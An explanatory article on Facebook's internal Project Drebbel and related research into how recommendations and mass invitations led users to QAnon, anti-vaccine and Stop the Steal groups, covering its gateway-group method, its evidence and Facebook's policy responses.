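# Project Drebbel: Facebook's research on how users reached QAnon and anti-vaccine groups

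## Facebook groups, their recommendations and the warnings before 2021

Project Drebbel was a 2021 research effort inside Facebook that traced how users came to join harmful groups, including groups that promoted the QAnon conspiracy theory or opposed vaccines. It became public because Frances Haugen, a former product manager at the company, disclosed internal documents that year to the US Securities and Exchange Commission and to Congress. According to CNN's *Internal Facebook documents revealed*, a consortium of 17 American news organizations then obtained the redacted copies that Congress had received. The collection, which contains more than 1,300 documents, became known as the Facebook Papers. Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues later published many of them, including one on Drebbel, in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself* on the technology site Gizmodo.

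QAnon's followers believe "that the world is run by a cabal of Satan-worshiping pedophiles," according to a New York Times description quoted in Snopes' *QAnon Still Thrives on Facebook Nearly a Year After 'Ban'* (2021). The anti-vaccine movement campaigns against vaccination, mostly on false claims that vaccines do more harm than good. Some Facebook users followed both. Dwoskin reported in *Massive Facebook study on users' doubt in vaccines* (2021) that the company's own research on vaccine doubts had found a connection to QAnon.

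### How Facebook suggests groups

A Facebook group is a space on the site where members post and comment. Administrators, or admins, run it and decide who may join. In a private group, only members can read the posts. People reach groups through searches, invitations, links in posts, or Facebook's suggestions.

The suggestions come from a recommender, software that chooses which posts, accounts or groups to suggest to each user. Facebook recommends groups through a feature called "Groups You Should Join", or GYSJ. It bases its suggestions on the groups a user already belongs to, called seeds, so joining a group can change later suggestions.

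Facebook used engagement optimization, which ranked items higher the more likely a user was to click, join, comment or share. Internal documents in CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon* show the weights that Facebook adopted for its News Feed in 2018. A like earned a post one point, while a reshare or an emoji reaction such as "Love" or "Angry" earned five. A comment earned 15 points, or 30 if it included a photo, video or link, whether the user approved of the post or objected to it. Facebook cut the weight of the "Angry" reaction to 1.5 points in early 2020 and to zero that September.

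These weights applied to posts, but Haugen described the ranking of groups as much the same. In the House January 6th Select Committee's *Continued Interview of Frances Haugen* (2021), she told congressional staff that Facebook treated groups with a lot of engagement as higher quality. She also said Facebook had a commercial reason to promote groups, because people who see only posts from friends and family run out of material sooner, spend less time on the site and see fewer advertisements.

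Invitations worked partly outside this system. Haugen said that for 30 days after someone invited a user to a group, the group's posts could appear in that user's feed even if the user had not accepted. If the user reacted to one, Facebook counted the reaction as a follow.

In the documents, a non-recommendable ("non-rec") group is one that may stay on Facebook but that the recommender should not suggest. In 2020 the company promised to stop suggesting health groups and political groups. A holdout is a randomly chosen set of users from whom Facebook withholds a feature to measure its effect. If people without GYSJ join fewer extremist groups than people with it, the difference is an estimate of how many of those joins GYSJ causes. Records of clicks and joins are not enough to estimate this, because they show how a person reached a group but not whether the person would have reached it another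 way.

### The 2016 finding and the turn towards groups

*Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020), a Wall Street Journal article, revealed that Facebook had known of a problem with its group suggestions since at least 2016. A presentation that year, credited to the Facebook researcher and sociologist Monica Lee, covered large political groups in Germany. Extremist content was thriving in more than a third of them. Most of the groups were private or secret, and a subset of hyperactive users had an outsized influence on them. According to the presentation, "64% of all extremist group joins are due to our recommendation tools." Most of those joins came through Groups You Should Join (GYSJ) and a similar feature called Discover.

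Haugen later recalled the figure as 65% and applied it to neo-Nazi groups in Germany. The slide gives 64%, and its wording refers to extremist groups in general.

Facebook's recommendation tools accounted for about 64% of joins to extremist groups, but some of those people would presumably have found the same groups by searching or through a friend. Only a holdout, a set of users who were shown no recommendations, could have shown how many. Horwitz and Seetharaman also give no figure for ordinary groups. If the tools accounted for a similar share of joins to gardening groups, then recommendations were the usual way into any group, and the tools did not steer people towards extremism in particular. Either way, Facebook was recommending extremist groups to people who had not asked for them, and it could have stopped without deleting any groups.

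Facebook would not tell the two reporters how it had dealt with the finding. A spokeswoman said the company had "learned a lot since 2016" and had built a robust integrity team, its name for staff who work against harmful content. According to a later Journal article, excerpted on Election Law Blog, Facebook said it had fixed the recommendation problems. The same article reports that by August 2020 an internal presentation again showed hyperpartisan American groups using Facebook's tools to grow.

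Facebook had given groups a larger place on the site. Its 2018 ranking change, called "Meaningful Social Interactions", also boosted group recommendations, and outsiders objected at once. The Markup's *Inside The Facebook Papers* (2021) quotes the security researcher Renée DiResta as saying around that time: "The groups recommendation engine is a conspiracy correlation index." Her remark fits a recommender that suggests groups based on those a user has already joined. People who join a group about one conspiracy theory often belong to groups about others, so such a recommender would suggest those other groups to someone who had joined the first.

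Some employees were working on remedies. A task force named Common Ground, which was active in 2017 and 2018 before it disbanded, proposed that Facebook suggest a wider range of groups than people would ordinarily come across. Its members warned that such ideas might lower engagement, and called some of them "antigrowth". Another team wanted to limit the influence of hyperactive users, because a person who interacted with 1,500 posts counted for far more in the engagement metrics than one who interacted with 15. People briefed on the meeting told Horwitz and Seetharaman that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, approved that plan but cut its weighting by 80%.

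### Carol Smith and Karen Jones

In July 2019 a Facebook researcher used a test account to see what Facebook would recommend to a new user, and described the results in "Carol's Journey to QAnon". The account was for Carol Smith, an invented conservative mother from North Carolina, and had no friends. The researcher first followed a few well-known pages, including those of Fox News, Donald Trump and Melania Trump, then engaged only with what Facebook suggested.

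According to extracts from the study in VICE's *Facebook Knew It Was Fueling QAnon*, the suggested pages "had already devolved toward polarizing content" within one day. Conspiracy content followed within two days, and the first QAnon recommendation in less than a week. In an interview with Haugen, the House January 6th Select Committee's investigators noted for the record that suggestions with implicit QAnon content had come before the explicit one. Haugen, who had the document open, pointed out how quickly GYSJ had filled up with only political and right-leaning groups.

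She also drew attention to a less famous passage about several of the suggested pages and groups. Facebook staff had already deleted many items from them, and they often shared the same admins. Some of those admins had previously lost groups for "coordinated inauthentic behavior", the company's term for networks of accounts that deceive others about who is behind them.

The same researcher ran a liberal counterpart, an account named Karen Jones. CBS News reported that within days the account was receiving "Moscow Mitch" memes, which mocked the Republican senator Mitch McConnell for blocking election-security bills. An earlier test account in India had filled up with violent images connected to the border conflict with Pakistan.

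Haugen told the committee that all these tests had found the same drift towards extremes. Ryan Mac, a New York Times reporter who had read the American reports, was more careful in The Takeaway's *The Role Facebook Played in the Attack on the U.S. Capitol*. The left-leaning account got pages that passed off old news as new and spread inaccurate memes about Trump, but Mac did not see it pushed towards a conspiracy theory. Mac's version is safer to rely on. The difference between this account and Carol's does not prove that the recommender treated the two sides differently. Facebook's integrity researchers had already found a larger infrastructure of accounts and publishers on the American far right than on the far left, so there may have been more far-right material for Carol's account to run into.

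The test with Carol's invented account showed that Facebook's recommender could lead a user to QAnon within days if the user started with a handful of mainstream conservative pages and accepted its suggestions. It could not show how many real people took that path. Most users ignore most suggestions, and most have friends and years of activity that also shape what they see, whereas the recommender had almost nothing but a few political pages on which to base Carol's suggestions. Because no real person was behind the account, the test also could not show whether the recommendations changed anyone's beliefs. With only one account on each side, some of the difference between them may be due to chance.

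Facebook cited these limits in its public response. According to The Markup, it said the Carol study was "a study of a hypothetical user" and that it had since made many changes to group recommendations. It had been much ruder about a similar outside test in 2017. The journalist responsible recalls in the newsletter Garbage Day that Facebook told him, "This isn't an experiment; it's a stunt." Two years later, Facebook's own researcher used the same method. A spokesperson also praised the Carol study to CBS News as "a perfect example" of research that improves the company's systems, and said it had helped inform the decision to remove QAnon.

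The objection is fair about the number of people affected, but it does not change the finding about admins with a bad record. The recommender drew from a pool that included those admins' groups, whether or not the person receiving the recommendations was real.

### The QAnon removals of 2020

More than a year passed between the Carol study and the first large removal. On August 12, 2020, Sen and Zadrozny (2020) reported in *QAnon groups have millions of members on Facebook, documents show* that an internal Facebook investigation had counted thousands of QAnon groups and pages with millions of members and followers. Most of the groups were private, which is one reason outsiders had not grasped the scale.

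A week later Facebook removed QAnon groups and pages in which people discussed potential violence, and restricted the reach of many others. In October it banned all groups and pages that represented QAnon, whether or not people discussed violence in them.

An employee who resigned in August 2020 complained in a farewell note that staff had known for over a year that recommendations "can very quickly lead users down the path to conspiracy theories and groups", but managers had hesitated to ban or filter QAnon groups until the week before. The employee wrote, "We were willing to act only after things had spiraled into a dire state."

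Facebook's rules caused part of the delay. A later internal report, which VICE quotes from Haugen's complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission, described QAnon material through most of 2020 as "non-violating", meaning that the posts, taken individually, broke no rule. The same report shows that invitations, as well as recommendations, brought users to groups. One QAnon supporter had sent more than 377,000 group invitations in under five months, or roughly 2,500 a day. Facebook limited users to 100 invitations a day before the election, then lifted the limit afterwards because it had slowed the growth of groups.

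The bans were also incomplete. In August 2021 Snopes easily found QAnon posts on Facebook, along with a QAnon group called Digital Soldiers United whose cover image read "Save The Children".

### Stop the Steal

The next movement, Stop the Steal, grew faster. Trump supporters who falsely believed that the vote was fraudulent started a Facebook group by that name on election night in November 2020. BuzzFeed News' *Hindsight Is 20/20* reports that the group gained more than 300,000 members in 24 hours. Facebook took it down on November 5, but copies replaced it. In March 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, an internal task force on harmful networks examined the episode in a report, which BuzzFeed News published in full the next month.

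The task force's main criticism was that Facebook had looked at "each entity individually, rather than as a cohesive movement", and so could remove a group only after that group had passed a threshold of violations. Most posts and comments did not count as violations, even when hate and threats surrounded them. Taken together, the Stop the Steal groups stood out, as nearly 43% had at least five pieces of content that Facebook classed as violence or incitement, compared with 0.89% of all civic groups.

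Haugen told the committee that until close to the election, the admins of a deleted group could open another under the same name with a clean record. She had sat in a review meeting where staff rejected an aggressive fix because it would have slightly slowed the growth of new groups.

The movement became visible when the task force mapped the connections between users. Of the 6,450 users who posted most heavily in the movement's language, 63% had interacted directly with one another. Invitations accounted for 67% of all joins, and 0.3% of inviters had sent 30% of the invitations. The largest group had 137 super-inviters, each with more than 500 invitees, and 88 of them were admins of other Stop the Steal groups. The first BuzzFeed News story credited these 137 people with all 67% of joins, which the full text does not support. There was also plenty of ordinary enthusiasm, since a third of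 joins involved no invitation and 82% of inviters had invited fewer than ten people.

Facebook's own recommender was the main route into the German groups, at 64% in 2016, whereas the main route here, at 67%, was through other users, who exploited a tool that let them send many invitations. Turning off suggestions would have reduced joins by the first route considerably but joins by the second much less, so any study of how people reached harmful groups had to follow both.

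Investigators also had to follow people from one group to the next. After Facebook disabled Stop the Steal groups, 20% of the groups that their members went on to join belonged to the Patriot Party, an attempt to found a new pro-Trump party. But only 1.1% of the members of Stop the Steal groups that Facebook had acted against joined a Patriot Party group that it also acted against. Reviewing a single group could not have revealed either pattern. The task force had traced the connection through what it called "a very manual process". Drebbel, under way by that spring, used a predictive model for this kind of tracing, working backwards from groups already classed as harmful to the gateway groups that people had joined before them.

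## How Drebbel found gateway groups and what it measured

Facebook's *Identifying pathways to harmful groups about nudity* (2021) gives the fullest public account of Drebbel's method. It explains how the company's researchers found gateway groups and tried the method on groups that had repeatedly broken the rules on nudity and sexual activity. The method works the same way for any subject, so the note also helps in interpreting the anti-vaccine figures from the same period. Cameron and colleagues list another of the project's documents as "Drebbel: System Intended to Measure Possibility of Digital Rabbitholes".

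The nudity note's numbers call for some care because its public text is a rough machine transcription of photographs, and some labels are missing. Cameron and Wodinsky report in *Yes, There Are More Facebook Papers. Yes, It's a Lot* that most of the leaked documents are photographs of a computer screen taken with a phone. The photographs of the note overlap, so a few figures, including those for GYSJ, appear twice and match, but most of the percentages appear only once. Anyone who registers can search the leaked documents in FBarchive, a collection at Harvard, and GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, has published instructions for using it.

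### Working backwards from a target group

The researchers first chose target groups, which Facebook already classed as harmful. For the nudity note, they took groups based in the United States that had received at least 60 strikes for nudity and sexual activity in March. A strike is Facebook's record that a piece of content broke a rule. This cutoff is easy to apply, but it favours large, busy groups and misses groups whose violations Facebook doesn't notice. It would probably miss a small private group whose members never report one another.

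Next they trained a classifier, a program that learns from past cases to sort new ones. It used the list of groups a user had joined to estimate the probability that the user would go on to join a target group. The researchers wrote that it predicted this "with high accuracy". High accuracy alone is weak evidence that the classifier worked well, because joining a target group is presumably rare. If one user in 100 joins, a program that always predicts "no" is right 99% of the time.

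They then went through each user's joins in order and recalculated the probability after every one. A jump suggested that the group the user had just joined might be a gateway. One person's jump could easily be chance, so they flagged a group only when the probability jumped for multiple users who joined it. They ranked the flagged groups by a "gateway score" and used the top 100 for most of their tests.

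In an invented example, a man joins a group for his home town, and the classifier puts his chance of joining a target group at 2%. The estimate rises to 3% when he joins a football supporters' group, and then to 21% when he joins a group called Late Night Chat. If the estimates for several hundred other people also jump when they join Late Night Chat, the method flags it as a gateway group. It does not flag the other two groups, although the man joined them earlier. The man has not yet joined a target group, and with an estimated chance of 21%, he probably never will.

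As described, the classifier uses only group memberships, not what people post in Late Night Chat, who invited the man or what he wanted there. Applying the method to a new subject therefore requires only a new list of target groups. In the comments under the note, an employee asked whether it would work for violence. A colleague replied that the workflow was "domain independent" and that they were already using it to find gateways to the militia network in Ethiopia, where a civil war had begun the previous November.

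The public text gives no results for Ethiopia, but the reply shows that Facebook was using the method where mistakes could be much more serious than in the nudity case. The method takes the list of target groups as given, so any error in that list carries over to the gateways. Deciding which armed groups count as harmful during a civil war is much harder than deciding whether a photograph breaks a nudity rule, which most people can agree on.

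### How people got from gateway groups to harmful ones

After finding the gateway groups, Facebook's researchers looked at how those groups' members had reached the target groups. GYSJ was the largest source listed, with 1,326,540 joins, of which 1,234,089 were confirmed. A source labelled "mobile_group_join" came next with 800,422, followed by "mobile_add_members" with 653,997. Search accounted for 247,682.

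GYSJ was the largest single source in this table, but it accounted for only about 28% of the joins listed. The table covers joins "over all time", which may include people who joined a target group before a gateway group. The transcription of a second table, which has smaller numbers, is missing the labels of its largest sources, so GYSJ's rank there is unknown.

Users confirmed 93% of the joins from GYSJ but only 62% of those from "mobile_add_members", which apparently counts people whom other members added from their phones. The gap makes sense because people who accept a suggestion have chosen the group, while those added by another member may not want to be there.

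The researchers also tested whether GYSJ led members of gateway groups into non-recommendable groups. Of the users who joined a top-100 gateway group, 10.77% "eventually joined a non-rec group through exposure to GYSJ", compared with 8.78% of those not exposed to it. If Facebook had chosen at random who saw GYSJ, these figures would mean that the feature drew about two in every 100 exposed users into such a group, and that more than four-fifths of the exposed users who joined one would have done so without it.

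But the note describes no random assignment, and exposure to GYSJ depends on what people do. Someone who opens Facebook every day sees more suggestions than someone who visits once a month, and probably joins more groups of every kind. The recommender also scores a group partly on how well it matches what the user tends to interact with, according to *Facebook Suggested Groups AI system*, Meta's public description of the feature. The people who see a borderline group suggested are therefore likely to be those most inclined to join one. Both effects would make GYSJ look more influential than it was.

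The phrase "through exposure to GYSJ" could mean that users joined by clicking on a suggestion. If so, the first percentage leaves out exposed users who joined some other way, while the second covers every route. The two would then not be comparable, and the true gap could be wider.

GYSJ could lead users to non-recommendable groups, even though the label exists to prevent that, most likely because Facebook took time to assess new groups. Haugen told the House January 6th Select Committee that there was a lag between a group's creation and the point at which Facebook could assess whether it was safe. During that time, the recommender could suggest a group that Facebook would later label non-recommendable.

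### Invitations and the one randomized test

Invitations were the other main route the researchers examined. About 730,000 invitations to the target groups, or 35% of the total, went to people who had already joined one of the top 100 gateway groups. Super-inviters sent 20% of these, or roughly 146,000.

The researchers had asked whether super-inviters were targeting gateway groups, but these figures are not enough to tell. If super-inviters also sent 20% of the invitations that went to everyone else, they were not singling out gateway groups. Members of gateway groups may also belong to many groups and have many contacts, and so receive more invitations of every kind. Still, 730,000 invitations is a lot, and even an unanswered one could put a group's posts in someone's feed.

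Facebook also suggested people for a user to invite, through a feature the note calls PYMI, apparently short for "People You May Invite". The researchers suspected that users who appeared in these suggestions went on to join more non-recommendable groups. In a long-term holdout, roughly equal fractions of users with and without the feature eventually joined such groups, which did not support their suspicion. The researchers also did not find enough evidence that friend suggestions, known as "People You May Know", led people to harmful groups.

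The holdout result is the note's best evidence about cause, and it is negative, but it covers only PYMI. A super-inviter working through a long list of names did not need Facebook's suggestions, so invitations could still have mattered a great deal even if PYMI did not. A holdout test of GYSJ would have been far more useful than the comparison of 10.77% with 8.78%.

### Whether the method found harmful groups

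The method did better at finding suspicious groups early. Facebook had labelled 47 of the top 100 gateway groups non-recommendable by the time the researchers wrote their note. The researchers had picked out 42 of those from patterns of membership before Facebook labelled them. They had trained the classifier only on nudity and sexual activity, so they did not expect it to find groups that Facebook labelled for other reasons.

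How impressive this is depends on how many similar groups Facebook labelled during the same period. If it was labelling nearly half of all large groups with a sexual theme, 47 out of 100 would be unremarkable. The labels would also not be an independent check if the staff who applied them had seen the list of gateway groups. The public text doesn't include either detail, but the timing is still encouraging.

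The researchers wrote that the gateway score had a "high correlation" with the number of a group's members whom Facebook considered non-recommendable, but the figure in their table appears to be 0.23, which is usually called weak (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). The correlation with the non-recommendable label itself appears to be only 0.085. These figures are consistent with the result for the top 100, because a score can be informative at the very top of a ranking and much less so for the thousands of groups below. But they suggest that Facebook could not safely have used the score alone to decide how to treat an ordinary group.

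The researchers stressed that "not all gateway groups are potentially problematic in and of themselves" and recommended combining the score with other signs of harm, such as the number of flagged members. More than half of their top 100 groups did not carry a "non-recommendable" label.

### The anti-vaccine count

An internal study dated March 2021 applied the idea of gateway groups to the anti-vaccine movement. According to Gizmodo, it found at least 913 anti-vaccine groups with 1.7 million users, a million of whom had joined through gateway groups. Gizmodo's article does not name Drebbel, but "gateway groups" was the project's term and the date fits the project's timeline.

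A million out of 1.7 million is about 59%, which is close to the 64% of joins to extremist groups in Germany that Facebook attributed to its recommendation tools in 2016. But the German figure describes how people joined, while the anti-vaccine figure, if the researchers used "via" as the nudity note suggests, describes which groups people had joined earlier. On that reading, a member of a gateway group who later joined an anti-vaccine group would count among the million whether they found it through GYSJ, a friend's invitation, a search or a link that another member had posted.

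Facebook's recommender was certainly one route open to them. The Markup's *Facebook Said It Would Stop Recommending Anti-Vaccine Groups. It Didn't* (2021) found that Facebook was still recommending anti-vaccine groups despite its promise to stop recommending health groups. Mass invitations were another route. In May 2020 a Facebook employee wrote that at least some groups opposed to quarantine had grown large because a few people were using automated tools to invite hundreds or thousands of users a day. Gizmodo's account does not break down the million by route.

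The count also lacks a comparison with similar users who never joined an anti-vaccine group. If the gateway groups were so large that 50% of those users belonged to one, 59% would hardly stand out, but it would be striking if only 5% did. The nudity method partly deals with this problem, because a group that everyone joins is of little use to a classifier in predicting who will join a target group.

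Neither Gizmodo's article nor the nudity note gives a similar breakdown for QAnon. The best evidence for the connection between QAnon and vaccines comes from a different Facebook study.

### 638 segments and the overlap with QAnon

That study, which Dwoskin described in March 2021, looked at where doubts about vaccines were concentrated. Facebook's data scientists divided the company's US users, groups and pages into 638 population segments, some with at least 3 million people. Software then tagged content that might make people hesitate to get vaccinated. Much of this content broke no rules, and some was reasonable, such as a comment from someone whose side effects had been worse than expected.

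Ten of the 638 segments contained half of all the tagged content. In the segment with the most tagged content, 111 users accounted for half of it. Gizmodo quotes a line, apparently from the same study, according to which 0.016% of authors in the top segment received half of the views of such content. If the 111 users are that 0.016%, the segment had about 690,000 authors, and the 111 received half of the views. A few people with very large followings could do that much more easily than they could write half of the posts.

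The researchers found significant overlap between communities that doubted vaccines and those affiliated with QAnon. Doubt was widespread in the QAnon segments, where the researchers linked it to distrust of elites and institutions. They thought QAnon might be causally connected to vaccine hesitancy, but they also found plenty of hesitancy in communities unaffiliated with QAnon, where people gave other reasons for it.

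QAnon groups may have persuaded their members to distrust vaccines. People who already distrusted institutions may have been drawn to both, or Facebook may have introduced the members of one movement to the other. The Guardian reported in 2020 that Facebook had recommended a QAnon group to a reporter's account after the account joined pro-Trump, anti-vaccine and anti-lockdown groups. Like the experiment with Carol Smith's invented account, this shows that Facebook could lead people to QAnon groups, but not how many it led there. To choose between these explanations, Facebook would need to know at least which groups people joined first. Drebbel's method followed individuals through time, unlike the segment study as Dwoskin and Gizmodo describe it.

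### Prediction and cause

The order of events alone does not establish a cause. Parents who buy a cot usually buy nappies soon afterwards, so a shop could use cot sales to predict nappy sales, but refusing to sell cots would not reduce the number of nappies people need. Joining a gateway group may likewise predict that someone will join a target group without causing them to do so. In the invented example, the man may have joined Late Night Chat because he was already looking for sexual content and it was the first group he found. The estimate jumped because his choice revealed an interest that the classifier could not detect earlier. He might have joined a target group even if Late Night Chat had not existed.

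This explanation is especially plausible for nudity, since people have always looked for it. It may be less plausible for QAnon, which few people would search for before hearing of it. Joining a group can also lead users to other groups, because GYSJ uses the group as a seed, its members post links to other groups, and people who send mass invitations can find new recruits there. A gateway group could therefore reveal an existing interest in some members and create one in others.

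Research on Reddit, a site made up of communities called subreddits, suggests that both happen. In *The Peripatetic Hater*, Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2024) identified 168 subreddits devoted to hatred of various groups. They found that users who became active in one of these subreddits joined other hate subreddits at roughly twice the rate of similar users who had not. Matching users this way is better than a simple before-and-after comparison, but it can account only for differences that the researchers can measure.

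Users who began in a misogynistic subreddit and later joined a racist one were more likely than others to have used racist vocabulary in the first subreddit before joining the second, so they already had some of the interest. After joining, they became more active in hate subreddits overall and adopted more of the new community's language, as one would expect if the community also influenced them. Hickey and colleagues also cite research on YouTube which found that people who watched extreme videos mostly arrived from outside the site and had shown high levels of racial and gender resentment beforehand.

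How much the cause matters depends on how Facebook uses gateway groups. The researchers hoped to add gateway groups to the company's existing models to catch more harmful groups, and for that purpose gateway groups only need to be good predictors. But if Facebook stops suggesting groups based on gateway memberships, harmful joins will fall only to the extent that those suggestions were causing them. Facebook could measure the drop with a holdout, a set of users who still get the suggestions.

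*The Politics of Covid Vaccine Hesitancy and Opposition* describes research by Johnson and Velasquez on parents with no particular interest in politics who used online forums while schools were closed. Supporters of alternative medicine posted their doubts about vaccines there, and through those posts the parents came into contact with conspiracy theories in Facebook groups. A Facebook parents' group where this happened could score highly as a gateway, even if almost everyone in it only wanted to talk about schools. From memberships alone, Drebbel's classifier could not distinguish it from a group that conspiracy theorists had set up to attract parents.

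Other Facebook staff were making predictions about individual people. Fox Business' *Facebook increasingly suppresses political movements it deems dangerous*, a republished Wall Street Journal report, describes work in early 2021 to map "information corridors", the networks of accounts, pages and groups through which a movement spreads. Facebook did this by using artificial intelligence to identify the people most likely to be drawn into such a movement. Matt Perault, a former director of public policy at Facebook who read some of the documents, called "predictive, behavioral censorship" fraught and doubted that its benefits would outweigh its harms. In the invented example, if Facebook restricted everyone whose estimated chance of joining a target group was 21%, and the estimates were accurate, it would restrict nearly four people who would not have joined for each one who would.

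## What Facebook did with the research, 2021 to 2026

In the nudity note, Facebook's researchers proposed remedies for the routes they had found. Most of the remedies would have left the gateway groups online but made it harder for people to move from them to harmful groups.

One remedy was to stop GYSJ from using the top gateway groups as seeds for its suggestions. In the invented example, the man's membership of Late Night Chat would no longer generate suggestions, but his home-town and football groups still would. He could stay in Late Night Chat, and Facebook would not have to decide whether the group was harmful, which is an advantage because many gateway groups may not have been. But the filter would not change how people found Late Night Chat, which GYSJ could still suggest to others.

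The researchers proposed limiting how many invitations super-inviters could send in bulk and adding friction to invitations, which usually means an extra step such as a confirmation screen. Facebook could have limited only the invitations that went to members of gateway groups, but the researchers called this "a more intrusive enforcement" and saw that Facebook would have to explain it to the people it restricted. It would also have achieved little, because super-inviters' invitations to members of the top 100 gateway groups made up only 7% of all invitations to the target groups.

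The researchers also wanted Facebook to show groups less prominently when the gateway score agreed with other evidence, such as strikes. They suggested adding gateway groups to the models used to decide which groups not to recommend, which might catch some groups before they received strikes.

The seed filter and the limit on super-inviters were still proposals when the researchers wrote the note. They were working with a "Deamplification team" to set up experiments, some on whole groups and others on single connections between a user and a group. Another team was helping them evaluate gateway groups as an input to existing models. The note contains no results from this work and no record that Facebook launched any of the remedies. Several measures that Facebook announced resemble them, but the resemblance is not enough to show that they came from Drebbel. The researchers used strikes from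 the month of March, so they almost certainly finished the note after Facebook announced its main changes to groups on March 17, 2021.

### The public promises

In September 2020, Facebook's vice president of engineering, Tom Alison (2020), announced in *Our Latest Steps to Keep Facebook Groups Safe* that the company was starting to leave health groups out of its recommendations. People could still search for these groups and invite friends to them. Facebook would also not recommend groups that repeatedly shared content that fact-checkers had rated false, and it would temporarily bar admins of deleted groups from creating any new group. Alison added that an existing policy stopped these admins from creating a group similar to the deleted one. Haugen recalled that they could reopen groups under the same name until close to the election, which suggests that Facebook enforced that policy poorly.

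Facebook then tightened its rules on content. According to *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020), a post the company revised as its rules changed, Facebook began removing debunked claims about COVID-19 vaccines in December 2020. On February 8, 2021, it extended the removals to false claims about vaccines in general, such as the claim that they cause autism. Groups that repeatedly shared such claims risked deletion. Facebook also banned the claim that COVID-19 was man-made, but lifted that ban in May because investigations into the virus's origin were continuing. A group that earned strikes for that claim in March would have earned none for it in June, so a list of target groups based on strikes can change even if the groups behave the same way.

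In *Reaching Billions of People With COVID-19 Vaccine Information*, Jin (2021) promised $120 million in advertising credits on the day of the February announcement to help health ministries, charities and UN agencies. But the World Health Organization and UNICEF declined to use free advertising from Facebook because it attracted anti-vaccine comments, according to WHYY's *Facebook froze as anti-vaccine comments swarmed users*, an Associated Press report based on the leaked documents.

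The changes of March 17 dealt with groups more directly. Facebook had recently stopped recommending political groups and newly created groups in the United States, and Alison (2021) announced in *Changes to Keep Facebook Groups Safe* that it was extending this worldwide. Leaving out new groups gave Facebook time to assess them, which addressed the lag that Haugen described. Groups that had started to break the rules would appear lower in recommendations. Facebook would warn people about to join a group with violations and limit notifications of invitations to it. Members with repeated violations would temporarily be unable to invite anyone to any group.

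All these penalties depended on rule violations, so they would not have affected Late Night Chat if nobody in it had broken a rule, no matter how many of its members went on to join harmful groups. Drebbel's seed filter was meant for such cases.

Mozilla's *Five years after its employees first raised alarms, Facebook finally faces reality* welcomed the new policies but reserved judgement on how Facebook would carry them out. Alison said in an interview that week that Facebook was investing aggressively in groups, according to NDTV.

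Other research from the same weeks did lead to changes. Facebook had tested ranking vaccine posts by trustworthiness instead of popularity for more than 6,000 users in four countries. WHYY reports that these users saw nearly 12% less content with debunked claims and 8% more from authoritative health organizations. One employee asked, "Is there any reason we wouldn't do this?" Facebook shelved some of the study's suggestions and put others into effect in April, about a month later, saying it had needed time to consider them. It did not act on a separate March proposal to turn off comments on vaccine posts until it could reliably detect anti-vaccine comments.

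### Why political groups kept coming back

The Markup, a non-profit newsroom, checked Facebook's promises by paying a national panel of Facebook users to share data from their feeds. *Facebook Said It Would Stop Pushing Users to Join Partisan Political Groups* (2021), published on January 19, reported that 12 of the 100 groups Facebook had recommended most often to more than 1,900 panellists were political. Eight days earlier, the company had repeated that it was "not recommending civic groups for people to join".

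Facebook staff began to investigate the same day, and the problem went up to Zuckerberg for review. The staff found two faults, according to leaked work logs that The Markup obtained. Facebook updated its list of political groups in real time, but its servers and users' devices stored the recommendations and in some cases refreshed them only every 24 to 48 hours, so a group could keep appearing after Facebook had classed it as political.

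The definition of a political group caused more trouble because Facebook's filter considered only the last seven days of a group's content. If the filter counted none of a group's posts as political for a week, the group dropped off the list and Facebook could recommend it again. Employees measured a "12% churn" in the list, which accounted for almost 90% of the times that users saw a political group recommended. Even a group called Candace Owens for POTUS, 2024, which Facebook recommended to more than 19% of the panel's Trump voters, would have stopped counting as political after a week of chat about other things. Jane Lytvynenko, a misinformation researcher at Harvard, thought Facebook might have been trying not to catch too many groups.

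An employee declared the problem "mitigated" on January 25, and political groups almost disappeared from the panel's recommendations. But they returned, and from February to June just under a third of the 2,315 panellists received at least one recommendation for a political group. Some of the recommended groups had members who advocated violence.

According to The Markup, Facebook replied that the groups in question made up only 0.2% of those recommended to the panel. Both figures could be right, because a small share of recommendations can still reach many people when Facebook makes recommendations constantly. If 0.2% of individual recommendations are for political groups and Facebook spreads them evenly, someone who sees 200 recommendations over several months, or fewer than two a day, has about a one-in-three chance of seeing a political group.

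### Anti-vaccine groups that looked like health groups

Between November 15, 2020, and May 1, 2021, Facebook recommended 31 groups or pages with misinformation about vaccines, masks or the pandemic to The Markup's panel, which had 3,156 members in this test. At least seven of the recommendations came after the February crackdown. One, on March 26, was for an 81-member group called "Covid-19 is a HOAX!"

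These numbers are small, and some of the recommendations were for pages, which the promise about health groups did not cover. One page had not posted since 2015. But more than a third of the panel received recommendations for groups with words such as "health", "COVID" or "vaccine" in their names. A Facebook spokesperson responded that the company used machine learning to exclude groups with a lot of medical advice, but still allowed groups about fitness or wellness. Alison had not mentioned this exception in the September announcement.

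Anti-vaccine groups that presented themselves as wellness groups could benefit from the exception. Erin Elizabeth, a prominent opponent of vaccines, ran two groups with more than 73,000 and 65,000 members, where advice about raw food appeared alongside conspiracy theories about Bill Gates. Elizabeth and other admins wrote "V" for vaccine so that Facebook's software would not recognize the subject. Facebook recommended both groups to panellists that winter and deleted them in the spring.

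The leaked logs explain only the failure with political groups. Coded language may partly explain the failure with anti-vaccine groups, since a filter for medical advice can miss it. Drebbel's classifier might have done better here because it did not depend on what people wrote.

Outsiders also saw far fewer anti-vaccine groups than Facebook did. In late April, Media Matters, an organization that monitors misinformation, found 117 active groups with roughly 275,000 members. Facebook had counted at least 913 groups and 1.7 million users the month before. Different definitions and some deletions may explain part of the gap.

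### What the removals achieved

In *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture* (2023), Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues examined whether deleting anti-vaccine content worked. They followed 114 anti-vaccine and 102 pro-vaccine pages, and 92 anti-vaccine and eight pro-vaccine groups, all public. Using data for the year up to November 15, 2020, just before the first big removal, they projected how many posts and how much engagement to expect if trends continued. They then compared the projections with what happened up to February 2022. The pro-vaccine pages and groups helped them separate the effect of Facebook's rules from that of other events.

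By the end, 37 of the anti-vaccine pages and 28 of the anti-vaccine groups were gone, nearly a third of each. The number of posts in the anti-vaccine groups fell to 32% of the number projected from the earlier trend. But total engagement with those posts was 33% higher than projected, so each post drew roughly four times the projected engagement. The posts also linked more often to unreliable websites.

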